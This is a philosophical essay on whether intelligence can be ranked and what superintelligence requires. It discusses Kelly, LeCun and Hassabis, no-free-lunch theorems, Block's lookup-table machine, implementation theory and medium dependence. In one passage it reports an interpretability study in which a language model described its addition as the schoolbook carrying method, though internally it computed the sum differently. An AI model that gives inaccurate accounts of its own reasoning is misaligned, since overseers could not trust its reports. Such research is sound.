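Temperature was an easy case in one respect, because objects left in contact reach the same temperature, which gives people an independent check on their instruments. There may be no single way to rank intelligence. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" meaningless because he sees intelligence as many kinds of cognition, each with its own scale. He points out that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence.

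Carlsmith answers that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. To make the point more exact, suppose a person and two machines each attempt a hundred problems of four kinds and solve the numbers shown in the table.

| | Proofs | Planning | Recall | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Machine A | 80 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Machine B | 95 | 40 | 95 | 45 |

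Machine A beats the person on all four scores. This comparison doesn't require combining the scores, and no choice of weights could reverse it. Replacing any column with another scale that keeps the same order wouldn't change the result either.

Machine B and the person are harder to compare. If all four abilities count equally, Machine B scores 275 and the person scores 220. If planning and conversation count three times as much as the others, the person scores 480 and Machine B scores 445. Kelly is right about pairs like this, where the answer depends on which abilities someone cares about most. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a formula that fixes the weights for every system, but ranking Machine A above the person doesn't require it.

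The longer the list of abilities being compared, the harder it is for any system to be better at all of them. If the list includes remembering where acorns are buried, humans no longer beat squirrels at everything, yet most people would still call humans more intelligent. They must be ignoring some abilities or giving them very little weight. Bostrom's phrase "practically every field" allows for this. It leaves borderline cases unsettled, but it clearly covers a machine that beat people at nearly everything they value.

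Kelly's better argument is that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He expects that no single machine will do everything better than people, just as no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. This prediction makes sense only if "better than people at everything" means something. Whether it comes true also depends on how much power and memory the machine has. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, as Carlsmith notes. A machine with far more power and memory could beat a person at both planning and proofs and still lose to another machine that specialised in proofs.

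### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public argument in December 2025 between LeCun and another leading AI researcher over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are specialists who only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

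Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines (Turing machines are idealised computers with unlimited memory) and said that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747.

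LeCun and three co-authors responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Neither standard is much use for comparing systems. A laptop with unlimited memory and time could compute anything computable, so on Hassabis's theoretical standard it would be as general as a brain. Every finite system can handle only a vanishing fraction of all possible problems, so on LeCun's standard a mouse, a person and a superintelligence would all score close to zero. Hassabis's remark about chess and the 747 is better evidence, because it concerns what people have done in the time they had.

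The two sides disagree much less about whether machines can surpass people. LeCun has said that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent" (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*). Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. After enough training, such a system could be in the position of Machine A on any list of human tasks. But they do not define "useful", so the problem of choosing a list remains for tasks that humans can't do.

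Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to get the best results, and think the AI that folds proteins should not be the same one that folds laundry. They accept that engineers could combine specialists into larger systems, and that a model can specialise internally by sending different queries to different parts of itself. If superintelligence is defined by behaviour, a combination of specialists that worked as a unit could still qualify.

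### No free lunch

Both sides of this dispute appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which has several versions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen, across all possible problems of sorting things into two classes.

The proof works by counting possible histories. Suppose a learner knows whether a lamp was on or off on each of three days and has to predict the fourth. For every possible history in which the lamp is on that day, there is another that is identical for the first three days but has the lamp off on the fourth. If all histories are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time, including expecting the past to continue.

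*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with more than two answers. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, so most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 is correct for exactly one nineteenth of them. One of these functions is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and it returns 9 for 0.

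If this average were the measure of intelligence, nothing could be more intelligent than anything else, and a person would do no better than a squirrel or a coin flip. The theorem therefore doesn't count against machines in particular. But it does mean that anyone who calls one learner better than another must be giving some problems more weight than others.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This is a good reason to doubt that anything could excel at every possible task. But the tasks that people can do are few and related, and a machine could exceed humans at all of them while being very bad at most others.

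The theorem also depends on treating all possible worlds as equally likely. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter call this assumption misguided, because it makes completely random data as likely as structured data. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Patterns allow shorter programs, and almost no random data has them. At most one in 1,024 random strings of bits has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string, whereas real datasets can often be compressed a great deal.

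Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one kind of learner could use patterns from very different subjects. They turned tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and fed them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones and generalised to new cases. Untrained language models with random settings also assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences. These results help explain how one type of system could do well at many tasks, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, have replaced specialised programs in many areas. But specialising can still help. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier systems because its designers concentrated on that one task.

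Ebtekar and colleagues agree that shared simplicity helps, but argue that past success alone cannot justify expecting more. Learning from experience which patterns to expect is another learning problem, so the theorem applies again. They imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function and survives each day only if it gives the right answer. If every possible function is equally common at the start, the creatures left after three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if functions that suit the world were already more common in the original population, and in nature, simple functions probably arise more often than complicated ones. Human intelligence therefore depends on structure in the world, as a machine's does, and the theorem gives no reason to think people are the best possible learners in a world with such structure.

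## Whether behaviour is enough: the machine that looks up every answer

Ranking machines by how many problems they solve ignores how they solve them. A machine with all the answers stored in it would get full marks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of such a machine, which could talk sensibly about anything but, in his view, had no intelligence at all.

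### Block's machine

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only so much, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

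The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can go on like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge says.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until someone notices the method. Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by accident, with no programmers to copy, because all it does is search a list.

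Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. Older objections to behaviourism don't refute this view, because an intelligent person who acts stupid still has the capacity, and it is hard to see how something stupid could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block's machine is stupid but imitates intelligence perfectly. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation although only one of them is intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. Block calls this doctrine psychologism.

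This gives Negarestani a clearer argument for a structural constraint than the passage on page 15 does, but the constraint is very weak, because Block rules out only one way of producing behaviour. He thinks Martians who reasoned by quite different mechanisms could be as intelligent as people. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he cannot say much more about it.

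*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, disputes that the fault is internal and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious difference from a person's behaviour is that the machine has nothing left to say after an hour. Block answers that programmers could make a table for a test of any fixed length, and that people have limits too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years. A critic might reply that people would keep going if they had unlimited memory and never died, whereas the table would still run out. Block agrees, but points out that this reply distinguishes a person's memory from the mechanisms that use it, and a behaviourist is not supposed to appeal to either.

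### The size of the table

At about 170 words a minute, an hour of talk is roughly 50,000 characters. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, so each one doubles the number of plausible conversations. There are therefore 2^50,000 plausible hour-long conversations, or about 10^15,000.

Block also describes a smaller version, which stores a single reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge does half the typing, this halves the exponent, to about 7,500. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters a turn, mostly common words, and gets about 10^367 possible inputs. Over roughly 50 exchanges, the table grows to about 10^17,500 entries. These estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but none of the tables could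 exist.

By one physical estimate, the universe can store about 10^120 bits. Even at one bit per entry, a table that filled it would cover only about 400 characters of conversation, because 2^400 is about 10^120. That is less than half a minute of talk, and doubling the storage would add only one character. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses a larger figure of 10^200 bits and finds that the table would cover about 670 characters. Even if that figure were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would cover less than five minutes.

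Block knew that his machine was impractical, but he argued that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible, and Shieber accepts this. Block also suggested that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber rejects this because the physical limit on information holds however finely matter can be divided.

Long before computers, Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" and thought that a machine would need a separate organ for each situation (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, 2003). He concluded that no machine could have enough organs to act as people do in all of life's situations. The arithmetic supports his conclusion for machines that work this way, but a machine can also use one part for many situations.

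### How a short procedure replaces a long list

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), shows the difference with two imaginary books. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section within it for every possible second number, and so on through the twentieth number, where the reader finds the sum. The person gives correct answers without adding anything. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A shorter edition with 10^20 entries would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

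Book B is a pamphlet with a 100-entry table of the sums of any two single digits, and instructions for using the table column by column and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised Book B would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition.

Levesque wants to answer the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following a book of rules to reply to messages in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Searle said that he still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorised the book. Levesque suspects that anyone who memorised such a book, if it could actually exist, would learn Chinese. He argues from addition because nobody knows what the Chinese book would contain. Addition is a clear example, but it can establish only a limited amount about conversation, which draws on much more than a procedure for sums.

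Book B still involves looking things up, but unlike Book A, it reuses the same 100 entries, even for lists that its author never considered. Similar reuse is possible in conversation. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks about it later. Block's table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Michio and every other name, whereas a program that can store and retrieve a name needs only one set.

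Block thought that enough tricks of this sort might shrink his machine to a feasible size without making it any smarter. McDermott answers that nobody has found tricks that reduce 10^17,500 by much. To find them, programmers would have to work out how to represent knowledge, how grammar relates to meaning and how speakers follow a topic, which are the research problems of AI. Every large saving depends on some regularity in language or in the world. A machine small enough to exist that can still talk about anything must therefore compress what it knows and generalise to new cases. This describes what Block's machine lacks more definitely than his own word "richness".

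Compression alone isn't enough for intelligence, since Book B has it and isn't intelligent. It matters in combination with a wide range of abilities. Block also objects to adding a rule against explosive growth to the definition of intelligence. Such a rule concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has conceded psychologism. He doubts that people would satisfy a strict version, since human methods may also become unmanageable on long enough problems.

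### What a judge can infer

Shieber grants that compactness is an internal property but argues that a conversation can reveal it. On his account, the judge must first infer how the machine would handle conversations nobody has tried, and then infer from this that the machine is compact.

If 75 out of 100 darts thrown at random at a partly red board land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a machine could reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in at least three quarters of *k* randomly chosen tests would be less than e^(−k/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

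The second step uses the size of the table. Storing only half of all possible conversations halves the table, which saves no more space than making each conversation one character shorter. If the tests last more than a minute, a table large enough to pass them could not fit in this universe. Shieber likens the reasoning to an interactive proof, a method in computer science for checking a claim by asking random questions and accepting a tiny, known risk of error.

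Block's machine therefore shows that behaviour does not define intelligence, but its size shows that behaviour can be very good evidence of internal organisation. Fever is likewise evidence of infection without defining it. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and allows that some other argument might show that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent.

The weakest part of his case is the assumption that tests are chosen at random. Human judges ask whatever occurs to them, and many think of the same questions. A builder who could guess the likely questions could store good answers to those and neglect the rest, so unusual questions are a better test than ordinary ones.

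### Whether the table could be intelligent after all

In his main reply to Block, which does not depend on the table's size, McDermott asks how the table could come into existence. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass the test. Suppose this program is intelligent. Software that prepares programs to run often speeds them up by writing out each repetition of an instruction in full. McDermott does the same to the conversation. He works out in advance the program's reply to each thing the judge might type first and stores it, then does the same for each possible second remark, and so on until the hour is used up. This leaves only a gigantic list of replies, which is Block's table.

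The program's replies never change during this process, and no single step seems to remove its intelligence. McDermott concludes that nobody can simply assume the table is unintelligent. He suspects people assume this because they picture a clerk looking up replies and wrongly treat the clerk's ignorance as the machine's.

Small steps can still add up to a large change, even if none of them is decisive. McDermott himself disqualifies a table made by actors improvising every conversation, because it would only pass on what was in the actors' minds. But storing the model's replies in advance also means running the model's own steps for every conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, it did its thinking then, and the table is a recording, much like the actors' table. McDermott calls the process of making the table mindless, which is hard to accept if the model is not mindless when it runs.

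### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

Machines now pass tests of this kind. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego mentions a study from March 2025 in which judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. The four work at the university in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They define general intelligence as breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) together with depth (strong performance in each area).

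According to Johnson, they look for increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test, as people do when they judge one another. The first tier is ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They judged that the best language models had met both tiers. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they do not consider necessary because few humans make any.

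They also reject several requirements that people do not meet. Nobody knows everything, and people misremember, so a model's errors do not disqualify it. They argue that its lack of a body does not disqualify it either, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that they never say what intelligence is. He makes three complaints about their definition:

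- It is circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks, and a cognitive task is presumably one that requires intelligence.
- It is too broad. Someone who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove that a nugget is gold and not pyrite, and a definition based on performance cannot separate intelligence from a good imitation.
- It lists effects of intelligence instead of its essence. Feser thinks that people can do mathematics and science because they can form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

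Chen and colleagues can easily answer the first complaint by listing the tasks, as Carlsmith does, and dropping the word "cognitive". The second complaint is correct about definitions, as Block's machine shows. But Chen and colleagues can offer their tiers as evidence instead, just as a prospector can rule out pyrite by its lower density without defining gold. The size of the table rules out the crudest imitation. They still need to answer the third complaint more fully, because they say little about what produces the performance. However, the abilities Feser names are things a system does, so researchers can look for them in a machine.

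Feser denies that any such search could succeed. He compares AI to stage magic, which can only imitate real magic because of the methods magicians use. Computers, he argues, respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings, so better programs only make the imitation more convincing. But neurons also respond only to physical properties, such as voltages and chemical concentrations. If that rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain. Feser can reply that the human intellect is more than the brain, because he is not a physicalist. Physicalists need some other reason to treat computers and brains differently, and the obvious candidate is a difference in organisation.

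### Looking inside a language model

A language model is far too small to be Block's table. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By the earlier arithmetic, a table of that size would run out after about 44 characters. But a model's size does not show how much it works out and how much it retrieves. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Bergen concedes that, although the field has built capable systems, "we do not understand why we were successful".

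*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's internal processing. This network used about 30 million features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. They then traced how the features influenced one another on particular questions, and tested their explanations by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

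When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum. The other took the final digits, 6 and 9, and retrieved the fact that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The second path works like the small table in Book B, and the model reused it in quite different contexts, such as predicting the year a journal volume appeared. But when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which didn't accurately describe what it had done.

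The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that it used the state as an intermediate step instead of simply recalling "Austin" as a stored reply. It first activated features for Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

In both examples, the model combines retrieval with computation, as Book B does, which is evidence against the idea that it only repeats stored answers. The examples don't show how often the model works this way. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a model may well recite an answer to one question and work out the next.

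The further a machine goes beyond what people know, the less plausible it is that someone stored its answers in advance. A team could in principle fill a table with human conversation, because people already know how to converse, but it would need extraordinary luck to fill one with proofs or discoveries that nobody had made.

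## What it takes for matter to have the right structure

If intelligence depends on internal organisation, as Block's machine suggests, a theory of intelligence needs a criterion for when a physical object has that organisation. For computers, the usual criterion is that the object implements a computation, meaning that its physical states carry out the steps of an abstract procedure. But implementation is hard to define without implying that rocks run software, and Negarestani uses this implication against the flat picture.

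### A rock that runs every program

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, takes no input, and always switches from one state to the other, like a blinking light.

Hilary Putnam, who had earlier proposed that mental states are computational states, argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements this automaton and every other automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep altering it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of physical states, which Putnam calls s1 to s7. If "A" is defined as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and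 "B" as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

Nothing in the rock suggests this grouping. Anyone who prefers an automaton that cycles through three states can regroup the same seven minutes:

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
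| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

The method works for an automaton of any complexity, so if running the right automaton is enough for having a mind, rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the basis of a theory of mind.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

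The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reports one reason for suspicion, an objection from the philosopher Jack Copeland that Putnam chooses the computation first and then divides up the rock's states to fit it. To label a rock's states as the steps of a chess program, someone would already have to know those steps, so the rock could not help anyone find a good move.

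### Conditions that the rock fails

Chalmers starts his repair from the difference between a rock and a real blinker. Whenever the blinker's light is on, it goes off next, however it came to be on. The rock merely happened to pass from s3 to s4. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. Chalmers therefore requires an implementation to satisfy counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. These must cover the whole automaton, including states it never enters on a particular run. If one of its rules is "from C, go to D", the object needs a physical state that counts as C and would lead to one that counts as D.

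Putnam's rock fails this test, but Chalmers shows that a rock with a clock and a dial would pass. A clock is any part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial is any part that stays where someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, an interpreter labels the clock's ticks A, B, A, B. When the dial is at 2, the interpreter labels them C, D and whatever follows. So if the rock had been in C, it would have moved to D. A clock and a dial are enough to implement every automaton that takes no inputs.

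Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. They take no inputs, so each follows a single path from any starting point, whereas what a person thinks next depends on what happens to them. An automaton with inputs can follow different paths depending on what it receives. A rock cannot implement one that holds a conversation, because a rock does not respond to what is said to it.

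Putnam's second argument for this case was that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. For example, two machines might both answer 0 to every number, the first without any calculation and the second, a prime-tester, only after working out whether the number is prime. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of everything anyone has typed into it, its physical state will be different after every possible series of inputs. An interpreter can then label each state with the one that the prime-tester would have reached. By the definition so far, the first machine implements the prime-tester, even though it never checks whether a number is prime. Block's lookup table might likewise count as running any program that gives the same replies, and internal organisation would again make no difference.

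To prevent this, Chalmers makes each of the automaton's states a list of components, each of which must have its own region in the physical object. In a chip that adds 27 and 15, for example, every column has separate places for its digit and its carry. Flipping the carry leaving the second column would change the digit in the third column but not the digit in the first. An object implements the adder only if all such statements about its parts are true. A machine that just lists its inputs does not implement the adder, because no separate part of it acts as the carry.

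An interpreter could still cheat by having every part keep a record of every other part. But with three parts, the object would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Like Block's table, it is logically possible but could never exist. Chalmers thinks such objects should not count as implementations, but leaves open what extra condition would exclude them. He also suspects that his condition is too strict in one respect, since many ordinary computers move a stored value around in memory instead of keeping it in a fixed region.

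### Objections from Searle, Bishop and Shagrir

Searle expected repairs of this kind and thought they would probably block the conclusion that a wall runs Wordstar. His deeper objection is that computation is "not intrinsic to physics". People define a carburettor by its physical effects, which is why nobody could make one out of pigeons. But he argues that something is a computer only because an observer assigns 0s and 1s to its states.

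The labels are conventional, and changing them can change which function a component computes. Take a component whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means 1, and "or" if high means 0. Shagrir argues that the right computation cannot be sufficient for a mind, because one system can implement several automata at once, and those automata might correspond to different minds.

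Chalmers replies that observers may choose among the descriptions that fit an object, but whether a description fits is not up to them. Under either labelling, the component's output depends on its inputs in the same way, and no labelling makes a wall respond to a keyboard. Chalmers also accepts that one piece of matter could support two minds. This reply seems enough for a theory of intelligence, at least if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, since a chess player who relabelled the pieces would still have to find a way out of check.

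In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop returns to the states that an object actually goes through. Over any finite period, an open system can match the sequence of states of a given automaton, and Bishop denies that events which never happened can make a difference between the two. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle about consciousness. If someone cuts a brain connection that isn't carrying any signals, it is hard to see how the person's experience at that moment could change. But the puzzle is less troubling for intelligence, because intelligence is a capacity. Whether a student can do arithmetic depends on what they would have written if the exam had contained different sums.

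### Parts whose job is to compute

On Chalmers's account, nearly everything computes something. A rock implements a few simple automata, and a laptop differs from it in which automata it implements. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wants a sharper division between things that compute and things that don't. His mechanistic account defines a computer as a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing.

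What a mechanism can do depends on how its parts are organized. Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* contrasts mechanisms with aggregates, such as the concentration of a fluid, which stays the same when the particles change places. Two toothpicks stacked the right way can catapult a raisin, but one toothpick alone or two laid side by side cannot. Similarly, the heart pumps blood because its ventricles expel the blood and its valves stop it from flowing back.

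On Piccinini's account, a mechanism computes only if its job is to process something according to a rule, and that rule must depend only on differences that many materials could supply. An abacus qualifies because its rules concern the positions of beads and would be the same for wood or glass beads. A stomach has organised parts with jobs, but it doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food. A rock doesn't compute either, because it has no parts with jobs.

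Piccinini's account also explains mistakes better than a purely causal account does. If a calculator answers 41 for 27 plus 15, its circuits have still gone through some causal process, so on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. On Piccinini's account, it has malfunctioned, as a heart valve does when it leaks.

It is hard to say what gives a part its function. *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism* (Dewhurst and Isaac, 2021) lists several answers, including evolutionary history, selective pressures and objective goals. On the most modest answer, a part's function only reflects the researcher's interests, so computation again depends on an observer, as Searle argued. History is a firmer basis but has an odd consequence. Suppose lightning struck a heap of sand and by luck produced a perfect copy of a working chip. On this view the copy would not compute,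 because it has no history and no designer, even though people could use it just as they use the original. A requirement about history may help people decide which objects to call computers, but it cannot limit what an object is able to do.

In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed that a physical system implements a computation only if someone who knows its exact physical state can predict no more about the course of the computation than someone who knows only its label, such as 0 or 1. The condition does not mention the system's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rock that warms by one degree at a time in the morning sun, so that an interpreter can label its temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails because someone who knows its temperature can also tell whether this is the first 0 or the second. A device that really blinks between 0 and 1 passes because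 which 0 it is in makes no difference to what follows.

Dewhurst and Isaac raise a further problem for anyone who, like Negarestani, wants conditions at each level of organisation. There may be no single correct list of a brain's levels for a machine to reproduce. Neurons signal mainly across synapses, which suggests a neat hierarchy of molecules, synapses, cells and circuits. But neurons also affect their neighbours through the electric fields around them, and dividing the same tissue according to those effects gives different parts.

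Chalmers holds that an object implements a computation only if it has separate parts that influence one another in the pattern the computation specifies. Piccinini adds that doing so must be the parts' function. Both constraints exclude rocks and admit ordinary computers, but neither identifies which computations are intelligent, since an adder satisfies them as well as any chatbot does. Chalmers calls his account of implementation "the easy half" of a theory of mind.

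### How much the material matters

An ordinary computer can implement the right computation only if silicon can have the relevant organisation. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) ask why most philosophers still accept Putnam's earlier argument for multiple realizability after fifty years of objections. They suspect that people reason that thinking can run on many kinds of hardware because programs can, and thinking is a kind of computation.

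Polger and Shapiro doubt that thinking is literally computation. Neuroscientists constantly use computational models, but a process can be modelled computationally without being a computation. Digestion, for example, turns inputs into outputs, yet nobody regards a stomach as a computer. They also argue that even if minds did compute, it would not be obvious that they were multiply realizable. A model that leaves out a neuron's chemistry is a simplified description, and it does not show that the neuron would work without that chemistry.

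The dispute is partly about what counts as a different realizer. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, remove corks in the same way because both are rigid. Shapiro has argued that such cases are not really different realizations, since the difference in metal does not affect how they work. The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related point about Putnam's example of pain in octopuses. If pain is described broadly enough for octopuses and people to share it, and their brains are described just as broadly, the brains have a good deal in common too. A more detailed description would show differences between their brains, but probably also between their pains.

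If Shapiro is right, similar functions require similar structures. That would undermine the hope of studying the mind without looking at brains, but it would not obviously stop engineers from building an intelligent machine. A silicon machine could share the relevant structure with a brain, just as an aluminium corkscrew can share its design with a steel one.

A more serious obstacle is the number of things that neurons do. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) considers a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with chips. Each chip has the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces, so the person goes on talking as before. Making such a chip is harder than it sounds, because neurons do more than send and receive electrical pulses. They also respond to nitric oxide that diffuses through the tissue, and to molecules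 such as ATP, which cells use both for energy and as a signal. Other cells, called astrocytes, regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A chip that did everything a neuron does would have to detect and release these chemicals and change itself in response, which would make it very much like a neuron.

Cao remains a functionalist, but she thinks the brain does so much that few other materials could do the same. She also distinguishes the answer to a problem from the process that produces it. A chess move is the same whether a program displays it or speaks it, because people can translate between the two, but this doesn't show whether the thinking behind the move could take place in a different material.

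Her doubts concern the whole collection of states that make up a mind. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and she cites artificial networks that reproduce some abilities of the visual system. A superintelligence would need much more than a few narrow abilities, but it would not need to do most of what neurons do, such as respond to nitric oxide, which no field of science requires.

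### What engineers could afford to build

Many debates about material concern what is possible in principle. A computer made of water pipes could in principle run any program, but that is little help if it would have to be the size of Asia. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, proposes a stricter test. A system is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

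1. Some formal description of the system could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

"Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and the resources people are reasonably estimated to have. Chirimuuta thinks existing digital computers meet this standard, since engineers could probably build slower ones from other materials. A program can still need particular hardware in practice. For example, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

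Cao argues that brains fail the test. Artificial neural networks are feasible but leave out the chemistry, so they do not meet the second condition. A simulation that included every relevant molecule might meet it, but not the first. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a thousandth of a second takes a huge amount of computing.

Chirimuuta supports this with an argument about energy. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, it conveys one bit. If onlookers can tell eight angles apart, it conveys three bits, but they are more likely to misread it. The richer code is harder to transfer to something like a lamp that is only on or off, because it uses more of what an arm can do. Digital engineers leave some of a machine's physical capacity unused in return for precision and the freedom to reprogram. They also use energy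 to keep the machine's other properties from interfering, for instance by running fans to control its temperature. Brains could not evolve to work this way, because neurons need a lot of energy and animals have to find their own food. Instead, brains evolved to use whatever properties living cells already had, so their abilities now depend on those properties.

Chirimuuta cites estimates that a brain uses about 17 watts and a large computing cluster 2 megawatts, more than a hundred thousand times as much. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. By "human-like AGI" she means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own procedures.

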